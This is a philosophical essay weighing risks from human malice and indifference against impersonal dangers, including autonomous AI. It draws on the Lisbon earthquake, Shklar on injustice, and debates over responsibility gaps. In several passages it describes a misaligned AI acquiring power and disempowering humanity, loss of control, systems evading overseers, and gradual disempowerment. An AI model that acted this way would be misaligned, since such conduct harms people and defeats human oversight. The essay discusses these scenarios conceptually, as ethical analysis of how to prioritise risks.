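# Whether Dangers from Human Malice and Indifference Should Come before Impersonal Dangers and Autonomous AI

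## The claim and what "priority" can mean

Large-scale disasters have different kinds of causes. An asteroid impact is a natural hazard because no human act sets it off. A war, or a famine that a government does nothing to relieve, is a human-caused risk because it results from what people do or fail to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates this division, since a capable enough system might do great harm that no person wanted or ordered.

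Many writers hold that dangers from human malice (wanting others to be harmed) and indifference (failing to care about harm one could care about) should come before impersonal dangers, whose causes have no attitude towards their victims and cannot be blamed. On this view, an AI system acting on its own is an impersonal danger, like an asteroid.

The view is common in writing about AI for general readers. According to *Fear humans not artificial intelligence*, machines will threaten people in the foreseeable future only where humans direct them, out of malice or carelessness. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) expect that a "rogue human" using AI will do serious harm well before a rogue AI could.

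Some arguments resemble this one but make a different claim. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) fears the power that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at almost every intellectual task) would confer, and he recalls colonial powers that brushed indigenous peoples aside, often out of indifference rather than malice. But he expressly denies that he is worried about misuse instead of machines that escape control, and he does not consider the question of who ends up holding the power fundamental.

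### The argument in three steps

Set out as an argument, the claim runs as follows.

1. Dangers from human malice and indifference matter more than equal impersonal dangers.
2. Autonomous AI is relevantly like an impersonal danger.
3. So effort should go first to what people may do, including what they may do with AI.

A person can accept the opening comparison and still dispute the classification of AI. A system that makes plans and pursues goals may be more like a murderer than a rock, or the recklessness of the company that built it may make the harm a human one.

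The premises also don't establish the conclusion about effort. Together, they imply only that a human danger outranks an *equal* danger from autonomous AI. The conclusion depends on whether the actual dangers are equal, which the premises don't address.

The word "equal" is also ambiguous. If two dangers threaten the same number of lives, are equally likely and are equally hard to prevent, only a moral difference can put one ahead of the other. If they are equal only in the number of lives at stake, likelihood or ease of prevention can decide which comes first, and the argument becomes largely factual.

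### Terms for dangers from AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might qualify even if everyone survived its founding, while a plague that killed hundreds of millions might not if civilisation recovered. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known reason for treating existential risks separately. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people see a larger moral difference between peace and the 99 percent war than between the two wars. As an essay in The New York Review of Books recounts, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much larger, because the death of the last one percent would also destroy humanity's whole future.

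Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. A fraudster who has a chatbot write his letters misuses it, and so does a group that gets a model to help with a nerve agent. In misuse, the system may work exactly as designed, and human intent creates the risk (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, that criminal groups and attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

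Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. It can happen without ill will, because developers train these systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out the systems' aims line by line. If a firm rewards a cleaning robot whenever its camera detects no dirt, the robot may learn to cover the camera.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines misalignment as a propensity to act against human intentions *or values*. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) starts from a narrower definition, on which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A model that faithfully helps a poisoner is therefore aligned but misused on the narrow definition, while on the broad one it may also be misaligned, since it acts against most people's values. Any comparison between the dangers of misuse and misalignment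 needs the narrow definition, because only that one separates them.

Autonomous-system risk is the danger that an AI system does serious harm through its own actions, without a person directing that harm. Misalignment is the most discussed source of this risk, but a system with good aims could also cause serious harm by mistake. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, treats malicious people, misaligned systems and plain system failure as three routes by which the same dangerous capabilities could cause mass harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) characterizes an independent actor by five properties: capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence and strategic competence. Its model has separate variables for autonomous misalignment and human misuse and assigns no probability to either.

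*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines "loss of control" as scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. It adds that people could cause this deliberately by releasing highly autonomous systems, so the same disaster can involve both a human decision and a machine that nobody directs.

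Takeover, the seizure of lasting and unaccountable power over humanity, also has two forms. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider both in the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical AI that outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive work. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a misaligned AGI would have a reason to acquire them, and if it were strong enough it might disempower humanity to do so. An aligned AGI would lack that motive, but it would serve whoever controlled it, so a few people could use it to subjugate everyone else.

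### Five reasons for putting human dangers first

Five separate reasons can support the claim that human dangers matter more, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

Priority can mean that harm from human malice or indifference is worse in itself. On this view, the murder of a healthy thirty-year-old woman is worse than her death by lightning, although she loses the same years of life either way.

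Someone else may think a murder and a death by lightning equally bad, but still hold that there is a stronger duty to prevent the murder. A police force that ignored a known killer in order to put up lightning rods would fail in its duty to the victim. Duties bind particular people, and a police officer may have a stronger duty to prevent a murder than a passer-by has, even though how bad the murder is does not depend on who judges it.

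The remaining reasons are about facts. Human dangers may be more probable. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* relies largely on the judgement that extinction from a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. Human dangers may also do more harm, since an enemy, unlike a storm, can look for the place where an attack will kill the most people. Or they may be easier to reduce, since we can deter people, bargain with them or lock them up.

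It helps to keep these claims separate because different evidence bears on each. New data on how often AI systems evade their overseers could overturn a claim about probability, but not the belief that malice makes a death worse. A thought experiment comparing two otherwise equally bad deaths could overturn that belief without affecting the probability claim.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) offers some evidence about which kind of reason drives public argument. It used language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. In the average pair, causal claims made up 40.1 percent of the root disagreements, forecasts 25.7 percent, and values 11.1 percent. This evidence is only indirect, because the study compared people who expect disaster with people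 who do not, rather than people who fear misuse with people who fear autonomous AI. Still, it suggests that most of the disagreement is about likelihood and mechanism. Across all the AI topics in the interviews, though, speakers left 42.5 percent of their value premises unspoken, and a conviction that malice makes harm worse could easily go unspoken too.

### Attention and the next unit of effort

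A danger is salient when it holds people's attention. It has priority when the next unit of effort, such as an hour of a researcher's time or a million dollars, should go to it. For example, a shark sighting can empty a beach where the undertow is more likely to kill swimmers. A lifeguard can give the undertow priority and spend her morning on it while still keeping the shark in mind.

Part of the dispute about AI is only about how much attention each danger gets. A critic may be right that killer robots get too many headlines, but that would not show that research on autonomous AI gets too much money. Attention influences effort, since legislators and donors read the headlines, but the critic has to argue for that link in each case.

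Asking which danger is the "real" one blurs the distinction further. *The real AI nightmare*, an essay in the Los Angeles Times, warns against AI that does what humans want and concludes that "the real danger is us." A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that such phrases suggest, often without justification, that only one danger can be real, and so set up a conflict between goals that may support each other. The reader pointed out that nobody can guarantee that an AI will be compassionate to animals without being able to guarantee something about its behaviour. Asking where the next unit of effort should go avoids this problem, because both dangers can be real and both can receive work.

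That question has a simple arithmetical form:

*value of effort on risk i = cause weight × size of the loss × reduction in probability per unit of effort*

The letter *i* denotes the risk being considered. One calculates the value for each risk and gives the next unit of effort to the risk with the highest value.

Suppose a fire officer in a small town has one month of her crew's time and must choose between hunting an arsonist and protecting buildings from lightning.

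The cause weight is the factor by which a harm counts for more or less because of its cause. Suppose either fire would kill ten people, and a month's work would lower the chance of either by one percentage point. With a weight of 1 on both, the month is worth 1 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 lives whichever she chooses, so she has no reason to prefer one. If she gives deaths by arson a weight of 1.5, the hunt for the arsonist is worth 0.15 and takes priority.

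The size of the loss is how much the disaster would destroy if it happened. If the lightning threatened a hotel with forty guests and nothing else changed, protection from lightning would be worth 1 × 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, compared with 0.15 for hunting the arsonist. She would need a cause weight above 4 to choose the hunt.

The reduction in probability per unit of effort is different from the probability of the disaster itself. Suppose each building holds ten people again. The arsonist has a 30 percent chance of striking this year, and a month of night patrols would lower that to 29.5 percent. Lightning has a 2 percent chance of starting a fire, and a month spent installing lightning rods would eliminate that risk. With the extra weight on arson, the patrols are worth 1.5 × 10 × 0.005 = 0.075, and the rods are worth 1 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The rods therefore come first, although a lightning fire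 is less likely. Once they are up, another month of work on lightning would achieve nothing, so the crew should move to the patrols.

Most of the five reasons fit clearly into the formula. A belief that the harm is worse sets the cause weight, a larger outcome increases the size of the loss, and easier prevention increases the reduction per unit of effort.

Probability is not a separate factor, but it limits the possible reduction, since no amount of work can take more than two percentage points off a 2 percent chance. The reduction is proportional to probability only when effort removes a fixed share of a danger. For example, a programme that eliminates a tenth of any risk takes 3 points off a 30 percent chance and 0.2 points off a 2 percent chance.

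Duty is the hardest sense of priority to express in a weighted sum. We can represent a stronger duty as a higher cause weight, but then enough lives on the other side will always outweigh it. Someone who thinks preventing wrongs comes before preventing misfortunes, whatever the numbers, cannot accept any finite weight and would have to apply that priority as a rule before doing the sum.

If two dangers would both end in extinction, the loss is the same size, so their priority depends only on the cause weight and the reduction in probability.

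Work on AI can also change two probabilities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because people can carry out a plan with an AI system only if it reliably does what they want. Calculating the value of such work requires a term for each risk, one of them negative. In an invented example, a year of alignment research lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a human takeover by half a point, with equal losses in both cases. The research is clearly worth doing if the cause of the harm makes no difference, but it does more harm than good if harm from people counts more than four times as much as the same harm from a machine.

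## Malice, indifference and impersonal causes, and where autonomous AI falls

Whether autonomous AI is relevantly like an asteroid depends on what separates impersonal dangers from human ones. Philosophers and theologians have long similarly distinguished moral evil, such as murder, which comes from wrongdoing, from natural evil, such as a fatal disease, which comes from nature. "Evil" in this older usage covers anything bad that happens to people, whether or not anyone is wicked.

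### The Lisbon earthquake

On 1 November 1755 an earthquake struck Lisbon, followed by a tsunami and fires. The city had about 275,000 inhabitants and 20,000 buildings, only about 3,000 of which were fit to live in afterwards, according to *Paths of Providence*. Rodriguez-Pereyra, in *Rousseau versus Voltaire on Optimism*, gives a modern estimate of 15,000 to 20,000 deaths, up to 10,000 of them in Lisbon itself. Some people at the time put the number at 100,000.

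In a letter that November, Voltaire called the disaster "a cruel piece of natural philosophy". He then wrote a poem against the view that "all is well", which he attributed to the philosopher Leibniz and the poet Alexander Pope. Leibniz had held that this is the best of all possible worlds, so every evil in it somehow serves the good of the whole. In the English translation in Liberty Fund's *Voltaire laments the destruction of Lisbon in an earthquake*, Voltaire asks what crime the dead infants had committed, and whether Lisbon had more vice than London, Paris or Madrid. If the earthquake were a punishment for the guilty, God would have intended it. Voltaire's examples count against that reading, but he had no other explanation. Rodriguez-Pereyra thinks Voltaire's better objection is that Leibniz never explained how particular evils contribute to the goodness of the world.

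*Rousseau's Letter to Voltaire Regarding the Poem on the Lisbon Earthquake*, written in August 1756, argues that people are the only source of moral evil and also cause most of their physical misfortunes. Rousseau wrote that people, not nature, had crowded twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys together in Lisbon. He thought that if the residents had lived further apart and in lower houses, fewer would have died, or perhaps none. He added that many died because they stayed or went back for clothes, papers or money.

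Rousseau was right that the death toll in Lisbon depended on how people had built, but this doesn't divide the deaths between nature and man. Suppose the earthquake killed 10,000 people in Lisbon and would have killed 1,000 in a low, scattered town. Then 9,000 of the deaths depended on how the city was built, but they also depended on the earthquake, since the buildings would have stood without it. When two causes are both necessary for a death, it makes no sense to ask which one "really" caused it, and showing that one is human doesn't show that the other is unimportant.

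People can also contribute to a disaster without being at fault for it. A man who ran back for his papers helped cause his own death, but he wronged nobody. A builder who put up a tall house may have been trying to make room for a growing city. Rousseau's letter therefore helps explain where the harm came from but leaves open whether anyone was malicious, careless or merely unlucky.

Some natural harm remains even if Rousseau is right about cities. Rodriguez-Pereyra objects that animals often suffer without any human involvement, such as when one burns to death in a fire started by lightning. Rousseau knew that earthquakes in deserts could hurt wild animals, but he gave little weight to their suffering.

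### How the distinction changed

The philosopher Susan Neiman begins her history *Evil in Modern Thought* (2002) with the Lisbon earthquake of 1755. According to the summary in the Perpetrator Studies Network's *Neiman, Susan. Evil in Modern Thought* (2020), she holds that people before the earthquake used "evil" for both natural and moral harm to humanity, and that the sharp distinction between the two arose from the disaster. A review in the Times Literary Supplement (2002) presents Rousseau as the decisive figure in this change. For him, an earthquake is a morally neutral physical event, and good and evil belong only to human history.

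The dating is doubtful. A reviewer in The New Republic thought it foolish to expect such breaks between periods of thought to be accurate. Lilla (2003), reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, notes that Leibniz, who died in 1716, had already separated moral from natural evil. The change seems to have been in how people connected the two. On the older Christian view that Lilla describes, people suffer from nature because sin has corrupted the world, so even a flood has a moral explanation. Once people gave up that explanation, they saw a flood as only a natural event.

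Lilla also overstates when he writes that Rousseau refused to invoke moral evil at all, since the letter to Voltaire uses the term, but his larger point holds. Rousseau believed that people are naturally good and that evil entered through history, as societies grew away from nature. That makes humanity responsible as a species without making any particular person wicked. It also moves the blame to large social forces, which Lilla observes can look like blind fate to the individual living under them.

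Neiman's other turning point is Auschwitz. Humans plainly caused the harm there, but she argues that their intentions were often far less evil than the harm itself. Her main example comes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the deportations to the death camps. Lilla recounts that Arendt thought Eichmann should hang, although she did not find in him the evil will that traditional accounts of evil predict. Neiman concludes that great evil doesn't require evil intentions. She adds that the opposite belief helped totalitarian regimes, because people who felt no ill will could override their moral objections to what they were doing.

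If Neiman is right, we will misjudge some of the worst things people have done if we rank dangers by the malice behind them. The claim under discussion largely avoids this problem by adding indifference to malice. But Lilla argues that if social forces produce people like Eichmann, their acts also begin to look like natural events, and it becomes hard to call anything simply evil. Neiman replies that the causes of a crime don't reduce the criminal's responsibility. Poverty may help explain terrorism, and a government should relieve that poverty, but the terrorist is still to blame.

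### Misfortune and injustice

Rousseau asked who had caused the deaths in Lisbon, and the political theorist Judith Shklar later asked when the victims of a disaster have a right to complain. Her book *The Faces of Injustice* (1990) examines the difference between a misfortune, which people can only regret, and an injustice, about which they can be indignant. *Injustice and the Victim's Voice* (Yack, 1991) illustrates the usual view with dice: an unlucky roll is a misfortune, while a roll with loaded dice is an injustice. On this view, telling the two apart only requires looking for a person who broke a rule.

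Shklar thought this missed what she called passive injustice, failing to prevent a wrong or a disaster when one has the power and the opportunity. A neighbour who hears a man beating his wife and does nothing is passively unjust, and so is an official who ignores a danger he could have foreseen. In her view, an earthquake is always a misfortune, but it is also an injustice if less complacent officials could have prevented much of the suffering.

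This means the boundary can move. De Gruyter's *Injustice in the Era of Covid-19*, an essay by Shklar's German translator Hannes Bajohr, explains that a misfortune of a hundred years ago can be an injustice today, because technology and institutions now make a response possible. On Bajohr's account, the coronavirus pandemic became unjust because some governments denied the danger or responded slowly, not because anyone created the virus. Asteroid impacts are beginning to shift from misfortune toward injustice too. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. If a government one day has years of warning and the means to deflect an asteroid but does nothing, its citizens will be able to blame it for the impact.

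One possible reply to Shklar, which Yack attributes to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is to keep the usual view and add a clear list of duties to prevent harm. An official would then commit an injustice whenever he broke one. Shklar doubted that anyone could write such a list, because it would require knowing which harms were preventable, and victims, bystanders and officials see that differently. She may be too pessimistic, since building codes do spell out such duties for earthquakes. But a good code depends on what its writers know, and they may know little about a new technology.

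Bajohr concludes that there are no real natural disasters, which is a stronger claim than Shklar's argument needs. If an undetectable object struck the Earth tomorrow, no official would have failed anyone. Some dangers are beyond anyone's control, even though the boundary between what people can and cannot control shifts.

### Malice, callousness, negligence and structural harm

The words for human failings in this debate are easy to run together. A landlord with a faulty gas heater can illustrate the differences.

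A landlord who disables the gas alarm because he hates his tenant acts from **malice**, which means wanting someone to be harmed, either as an end in itself or out of hatred.

If he knows that the heater leaks and leaves it alone because the tenant's life matters little to him, he is guilty of **callousness**. A callous person knows about a harm or risk to others and gives it little or no weight. He would be just as content if nobody got hurt, as long as he lost nothing by it.

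If he never has the heater inspected, although any careful landlord would, he is guilty of **negligence**, which means failing to take the care one owes to others. He can be negligent without knowing about the leak, because negligence depends on what someone does, whatever his state of mind. Even a devoted parent can be negligent for a moment.

**Structural harm** occurs when many people's ordinary choices together produce a harm that none of them aimed at. Suppose owners charge what the market will bear, banks lend for new houses but not for repairs, and the council sets its inspection budget to keep taxes low. The poorest tenants may end up with the most dangerous heaters, even without a bad landlord.

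Cruelty overlaps with malice but differs from it. According to *Putting Public Cruelty First* (Invernizzi, 2026), Shklar defined cruelty as the strong deliberately inflicting pain on the weak to achieve some end. A torturer who wants only information is cruel by this definition, but he isn't malicious in the strict sense, because he would stop if the prisoner talked.

Indifference covers both callous people and people who never notice the harm because they never thought to look. Negligence often results from this second kind of indifference, though an honest lapse of memory does not. Lillehammer, a philosopher at Birkbeck, observes that writers often leave it unclear who is indifferent, to what and in what way. He also notes that some regard indifference as a virtue. Most people, for example, want a judge to be indifferent to a defendant's fame.

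Under these definitions, honest mistakes and much structural harm are caused by humans but involve neither malice nor indifference. So a reason to put malice and indifference first is not by itself a reason to put all human-caused risk first.

### Why nature's "indifference" is not a vice

Calling nature indifferent is at best a metaphor, because the universe has no capacity for caring, according to a commentary from the University of Colorado Boulder (2023). A callous landlord therefore differs from a storm, because the landlord fails to show care that people are capable of.

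*Why the indifference of the universe is irrelevant to life’s meaning* distinguishes two things people may mean by the metaphor of an indifferent universe. They may mean that the universe has no concern for us, or that it has no preferences about what we should do. Both are also true of a rock, without being criticisms of it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar argument in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Some people despair because human life seems to count for nothing in the universe. Williams answered that they confuse failing a test with there being no test. If the universe has no point of view, it cannot judge human affairs unimportant, and they can matter or fail to matter only from our point of view.

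Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, thinks Williams dismisses the question too quickly. For Kahane, taking the cosmic standpoint means considering everything of value everywhere and asking how much attention each thing deserves. People can do this without supposing that the universe itself has a point of view. He also distinguishes a thing's intrinsic value, which depends on what it is like in itself, from its significance, which depends on what else is in view. A stain on a suit is a small nuisance on an ordinary day, but the same stain deserves no attention during a tragedy.

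Kahane and Williams disagree about whether it makes sense to ask what has cosmic importance, but on either view nature's lack of concern has no bearing on how bad a natural disaster is. Kahane argues that if pain is bad because of how it feels, it is equally bad in a tiny universe and a vast one, wherever it occurs. One can extend this point to causes, since a broken leg hurts as much when a falling rock causes it as when a careless driver does. Whether the driver's carelessness adds some further badness is a separate question, which nature's indifference does not settle.

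In a later paper, *Is the universe indifferent?*, Kahane (2021) suggests that people who complain of an indifferent universe are mainly objecting to a mismatch between how the world goes and what has value, as when terrible things happen for no good reason. That complaint makes sense even if no one thinks the universe ought to have cared, and a similar complaint can apply to a machine that produces worthless results very efficiently.

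### Three tests

The discussion so far yields three separate tests for deciding how impersonal a danger is.

- **Origin:** did human acts create the danger? Rousseau's reply to Voltaire was about origin.
- **Attitude:** does the cause hold an attitude towards its victims, such as hatred or callous disregard?
- **Answerability:** can we blame someone for the danger, or reason with someone about it?

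The people we can reason with are not always the people we can blame. A parent can sometimes talk a toddler out of throwing a cup, though nobody would seriously blame the toddler for throwing it. We can blame a dead arsonist but can't reason with one.

Impersonal causes are defined only by attitude and answerability, so a danger that people created can still be impersonal. For example, a dam that bursts, like a river that floods, has no feelings about the village below.

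| Danger | Origin | Attitude | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Not human | None | Nobody, unless officials could have deflected it |
| Earthquake in a badly built city | The shock is natural; much of the death toll is human | None in the earthquake; builders may be callous | Builders and inspectors |
| Famine with hoarding | Often mixed: a drought starts the shortage and hoarders deepen it | Usually callousness, seldom malice | Hoarders, and officials who let them hoard |
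| Terrorist attack | Human | Malice, or willingness to kill for a cause | The attackers, though some will not bargain |
| Climate change | Human | Seldom malice; indifference in some people | Governments and firms, with blame spread very widely |
| Gradual disempowerment by AI | Human | Nobody need want it | Spread widely, and possibly shrinking over time |
| Misused AI system | Human | The user's malice or indifference | The user, and perhaps the developer |
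| Misaligned AI system | Human | Disputed for the system; its developers may be indifferent | Disputed for the system, and to some extent for its developers |

The asteroid is the only danger that is impersonal on every test, and only while nobody can deflect it. The terrorist attack and the misused AI system are human on every test. Most of the others are mixed, which explains why people can describe the same disaster so differently. For example, when the rains fail but the granaries are full, some people call the famine an act of God because of the drought, while others call it a crime because there was food.

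Humans cause climate change, but a commuter who drives to work has no attitude towards the people whose homes a flood will destroy decades later. Each driver's share is so small that it is hard to assign blame in proportion. It is easier to give drivers a reason to change, because a government can change the behaviour of millions of them with a single tax.

Gradual disempowerment has a similar structure. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues introduced the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and it involves no sudden takeover or AI system plotting against people. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI comes to do the work more cheaply, each firm or ministry has a reason to replace people with it. Each replacement weakens one of the pressures that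 kept the institution responsive to human wishes. The changes can also reinforce each other, as when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence laws. Humanity might eventually lose its influence for good without anyone choosing that outcome.

This would be structural harm on the largest scale, and it resembles the social forces that Lilla said could look like blind fate. It also fits awkwardly with the claim that human malice and indifference should come first. People cause it, so it isn't impersonal in the way an asteroid is, but a manager who buys cheaper software is neither malicious nor, in any ordinary sense, callous. People may also become less answerable as the process continues, because they can be held to account only while somebody else has the power to do it.

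Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) want dangers of this general kind to get more attention. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They recommend focusing less on the worst imaginable outcomes and more on how societies build and use AI. The argument about gradual disempowerment suggests that existential risk and social structure are less opposed as subjects than they suppose, since it reasons from social structure to an existential risk.

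### Artificial evil

On the standard view, human agents produce moral evil, nature produces natural evil, and complicated cases combine the two. Floridi and Sanders argued in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001) that autonomous software agents had made this division incomplete, and they proposed a third category, artificial evil. The harm such an agent does isn't natural, since the agent is an artefact, and it isn't straightforwardly moral evil if no person chose the harmful act.

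*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) gives three conditions for counting as an agent. The system must interact with its surroundings, be able to change its own state without an outside prompt (autonomy), and be able to change the rules by which it behaves (adaptability). A thermostat interacts with its surroundings but cannot change its own rules, while a program that learns from experience can.

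Floridi and Sanders then separated accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable, in their sense, if it is the source of a good or bad action, whether or not it has a mind. Responsibility requires intentions and other mental states. They compared agents that are accountable but not responsible to search-and-rescue dogs, which do good without being responsible for it in the way a person is. People can correct, disconnect or delete a software agent that does harm without having to think that it feels guilty.

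The philosopher Deborah Johnson disagreed in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She accepted that computer systems matter morally, because the purposes people design them for shape what they do. But she argued that the systems have no mental states and therefore no intentions to act, so one should always consider the designer and the user along with the machine.

The third category, artificial evil, is useful if it reminds people that a system someone built can cause harm without being anyone's tool. It would be harmful if it led them to stop looking for the person who built the system, and Johnson's objection guards against that. We can also call a disaster artificial evil without knowing whether the system had an attitude or whether its developers were careless.

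### Neither hate nor love

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that an AI does not hate you or love you, but you are made of atoms that it could use for something else. By this often-repeated remark he meant that a powerful system with almost any goal might destroy people without malice, as a side effect of pursuing that goal, much as a construction crew destroys an anthill.

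An AI system that plans may have a detailed model of the people in its way, including what they want and how they will react, and may give their welfare no weight when it chooses what to do. An asteroid contains no representation of the city it hits, so the two aren't necessarily alike, though the remark is sometimes taken to group them together. From the outside, the system's behavior looks much like the callousness of a contract killer, who need not hate his victim.

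Whether an AI system that harms people is callous depends on what callousness requires. If the system has no capacity to care, it is no more callous than a storm. Its developers could have built a system that gave weight to human welfare, but if they should have, the failing is theirs rather than the system's. The same uncertainty exists about people. Philosophers disagree about whether to blame a psychopath who understands that he is hurting someone but may be unable to see why that should stop him.

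There are at least three positions on whether a misaligned system has attitudes toward people. One is that it has none, because attitudes require feeling or consciousness. Another is that it has attitudes in a thinner sense, because it represents people and consistently treats their interests as irrelevant. A third is that future systems will be conscious, which would make real hatred possible. The answer might also depend on what people choose to build. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* raises the question of whether researchers ought to aim for systems that can set their own goals and care about them.

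In their review, Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable proportion of papers connected a loss of control over AI with mental states such as consciousness or self-awareness. This position requires the most assumptions. One author expected AI to develop motivations once it became aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues object that such claims are highly speculative, which is a fair criticism of those papers.

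But it does not count against Yudkowsky's remark, which requires only that a system pursue a goal competently. The review's sample also limits what it can show about the case for AI risk. The 81 papers are peer-reviewed work retrieved from two databases in September 2024, and the authors acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so an argument can be rare in the sample but common among people who worry about AI.

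### Responsibility gaps

If an autonomous system does harm and we cannot blame the system, it seems we should blame the people behind it. Some philosophers argue that sometimes we can't blame them either.

Andreas Matthias gave the argument its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. An ordinary machine meets these conditions because the manufacturer knows how it behaves and an operator who follows the manual can predict the result. A learning machine changes its behaviour in use, so the manufacturer cannot predict what it will do and the operator cannot step in quickly enough. We cannot hold the machine responsible instead, because it is not a person, so no one can justly answer for the harm it causes.

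Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers after they clearly show they want to surrender, and he asked who might be responsible for the war crime.

It is difficult to hold the programmers responsible, because they may have warned the army that the weapon could make such choices, and because the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its acts reflect their instructions. The officer who sent it out knew there was a risk, but Sparrow thought it unfair to hold him responsible for a decision he neither made nor could control. Holding the weapon itself responsible would require being able to punish it, and it is hard to see how to punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow believed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each such death, so he concluded that using these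 weapons would be unethical.

Other philosophers deny that the gap exists. Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that being in command can itself be a form of control, even when a subordinate makes the decision. We hold a general responsible for sending undisciplined troops into a village even though he cannot predict which soldier will fire. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice, which people can extend to new technologies even when a case doesn't exactly fit the old pattern.

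The replies are stronger when the developer knew that the system was unpredictable. A zoo owner who lets a tiger loose in a park cannot say whom it will bite, but he is responsible because he knew what kind of harm to expect. Matthias showed that a developer may be unable to foresee a particular act, but the developer may still be able to foresee that some serious harm is likely.

Ignorance is becoming a poor defence for very large dangers from AI, because a developer who has signed a public letter about them cannot later claim to have been unaware of the general risk. Bareis and colleagues list Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the notable signatories of such letters, one of which compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

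The gap is harder to close when responsibility is spread among many people. One firm may train a model, a second may adapt it, a third may connect it to a power grid, and a regulator may approve the connection on the evidence available. Even if each takes reasonable care, the system might still do great harm. That harm could be a misfortune with a human origin but no wrongdoer, as when a carefully built bridge collapses and kills people. We therefore cannot infer that someone is to blame just because people made the machine.

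After human extinction, nobody would be left to assign blame, so holding people answerable can matter only beforehand, while a regulator can still question a company and the company can still change its plans.

### Whether autonomous AI is an impersonal danger

Unlike an asteroid, an autonomous AI system exists because people choose to build it, and they could choose otherwise. Someone who prefers to guard against human-made dangers therefore has no reason, on that basis, to rank misaligned AI below human malice and indifference.

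The comparison with an asteroid works better for attitude, though it is still open to dispute. A misaligned system need not hate anyone, and it may be unable to care in the way that would make its disregard a vice. So if human dangers should come first because malice makes harm worse, there is considerable support for the premise that an autonomous AI system is itself relevantly like an impersonal danger.

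We probably cannot blame an AI system as we blame a murderer, which supports the premise about answerability. But we may be able to reason with it, which casts doubt on the premise. Unlike a rock, a system that understands language and plans ahead could in principle respond to an argument, a threat or an offer. Its developers can be blamed and reasoned with in the usual ways, at least when they knew of the danger and could have reduced it.

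The argument also overlooks the developers of autonomous AI, whose indifference can count as human indifference under its opening premise, which gives priority to dangers from human malice *and indifference*. If a company releases a system after its own engineers warn that they cannot control it, and the system acts on its own and kills thousands of people, the company's indifference is also a cause of the deaths. The disaster then belongs to both the category the argument puts first and the one it puts second, so the argument can't be used to put it second.

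A different company might test its system thoroughly, follow the best available advice and still fail to notice that the system has acquired a dangerous aim. No one in this case is malicious or indifferent, so the danger is much more like a natural disaster, even though people created it. How we classify autonomous AI therefore depends partly on how its developers behave, and two identical systems can be classified differently because one company was careful and the other was not.

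## Whether malice or indifference makes a harm worse

Suppose lightning kills one person, and a man shoots another because he hates her. The victims are the same age, and each dies instantly, without pain or fear, and loses forty good years. If the shooting is still the worse event, harm from malice has a cause weight above 1.

Real murders are usually worse than real lightning strikes for reasons that this comparison leaves out. The philosopher Seth Lazar describes some of them in *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*. An attack can frighten other people, disrupt plans they made assuming they were safe, and inspire imitators. Lazar calls these public harms, and they are smaller when few people hear of the attack and a society's institutions are strong. A planner should count them as part of the size of the loss, and apply the cause weight only to what is left once fear, grief and imitation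 are equal.

### If only welfare counts

Welfarists hold that outcomes are better or worse only because people's lives go better or worse. Hedonism, the simplest version, holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. In *Virtue as Loving the Good*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (2009) describes how the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick defended hedonism after arguing that virtue isn't good in itself. If vice isn't bad in itself either, the killer's hatred matters only for what it leads to. The two walkers lose the same pleasures, so on this view the cause weight is 1.

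Strictly, it could be a little less than 1. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) objects that hedonism implies a situation is better if a torturer enjoys his victim's pain than if he is indifferent to it. Hedonism would likewise imply that the walker's death is slightly less bad if a killer enjoyed shooting her than if lightning killed her.

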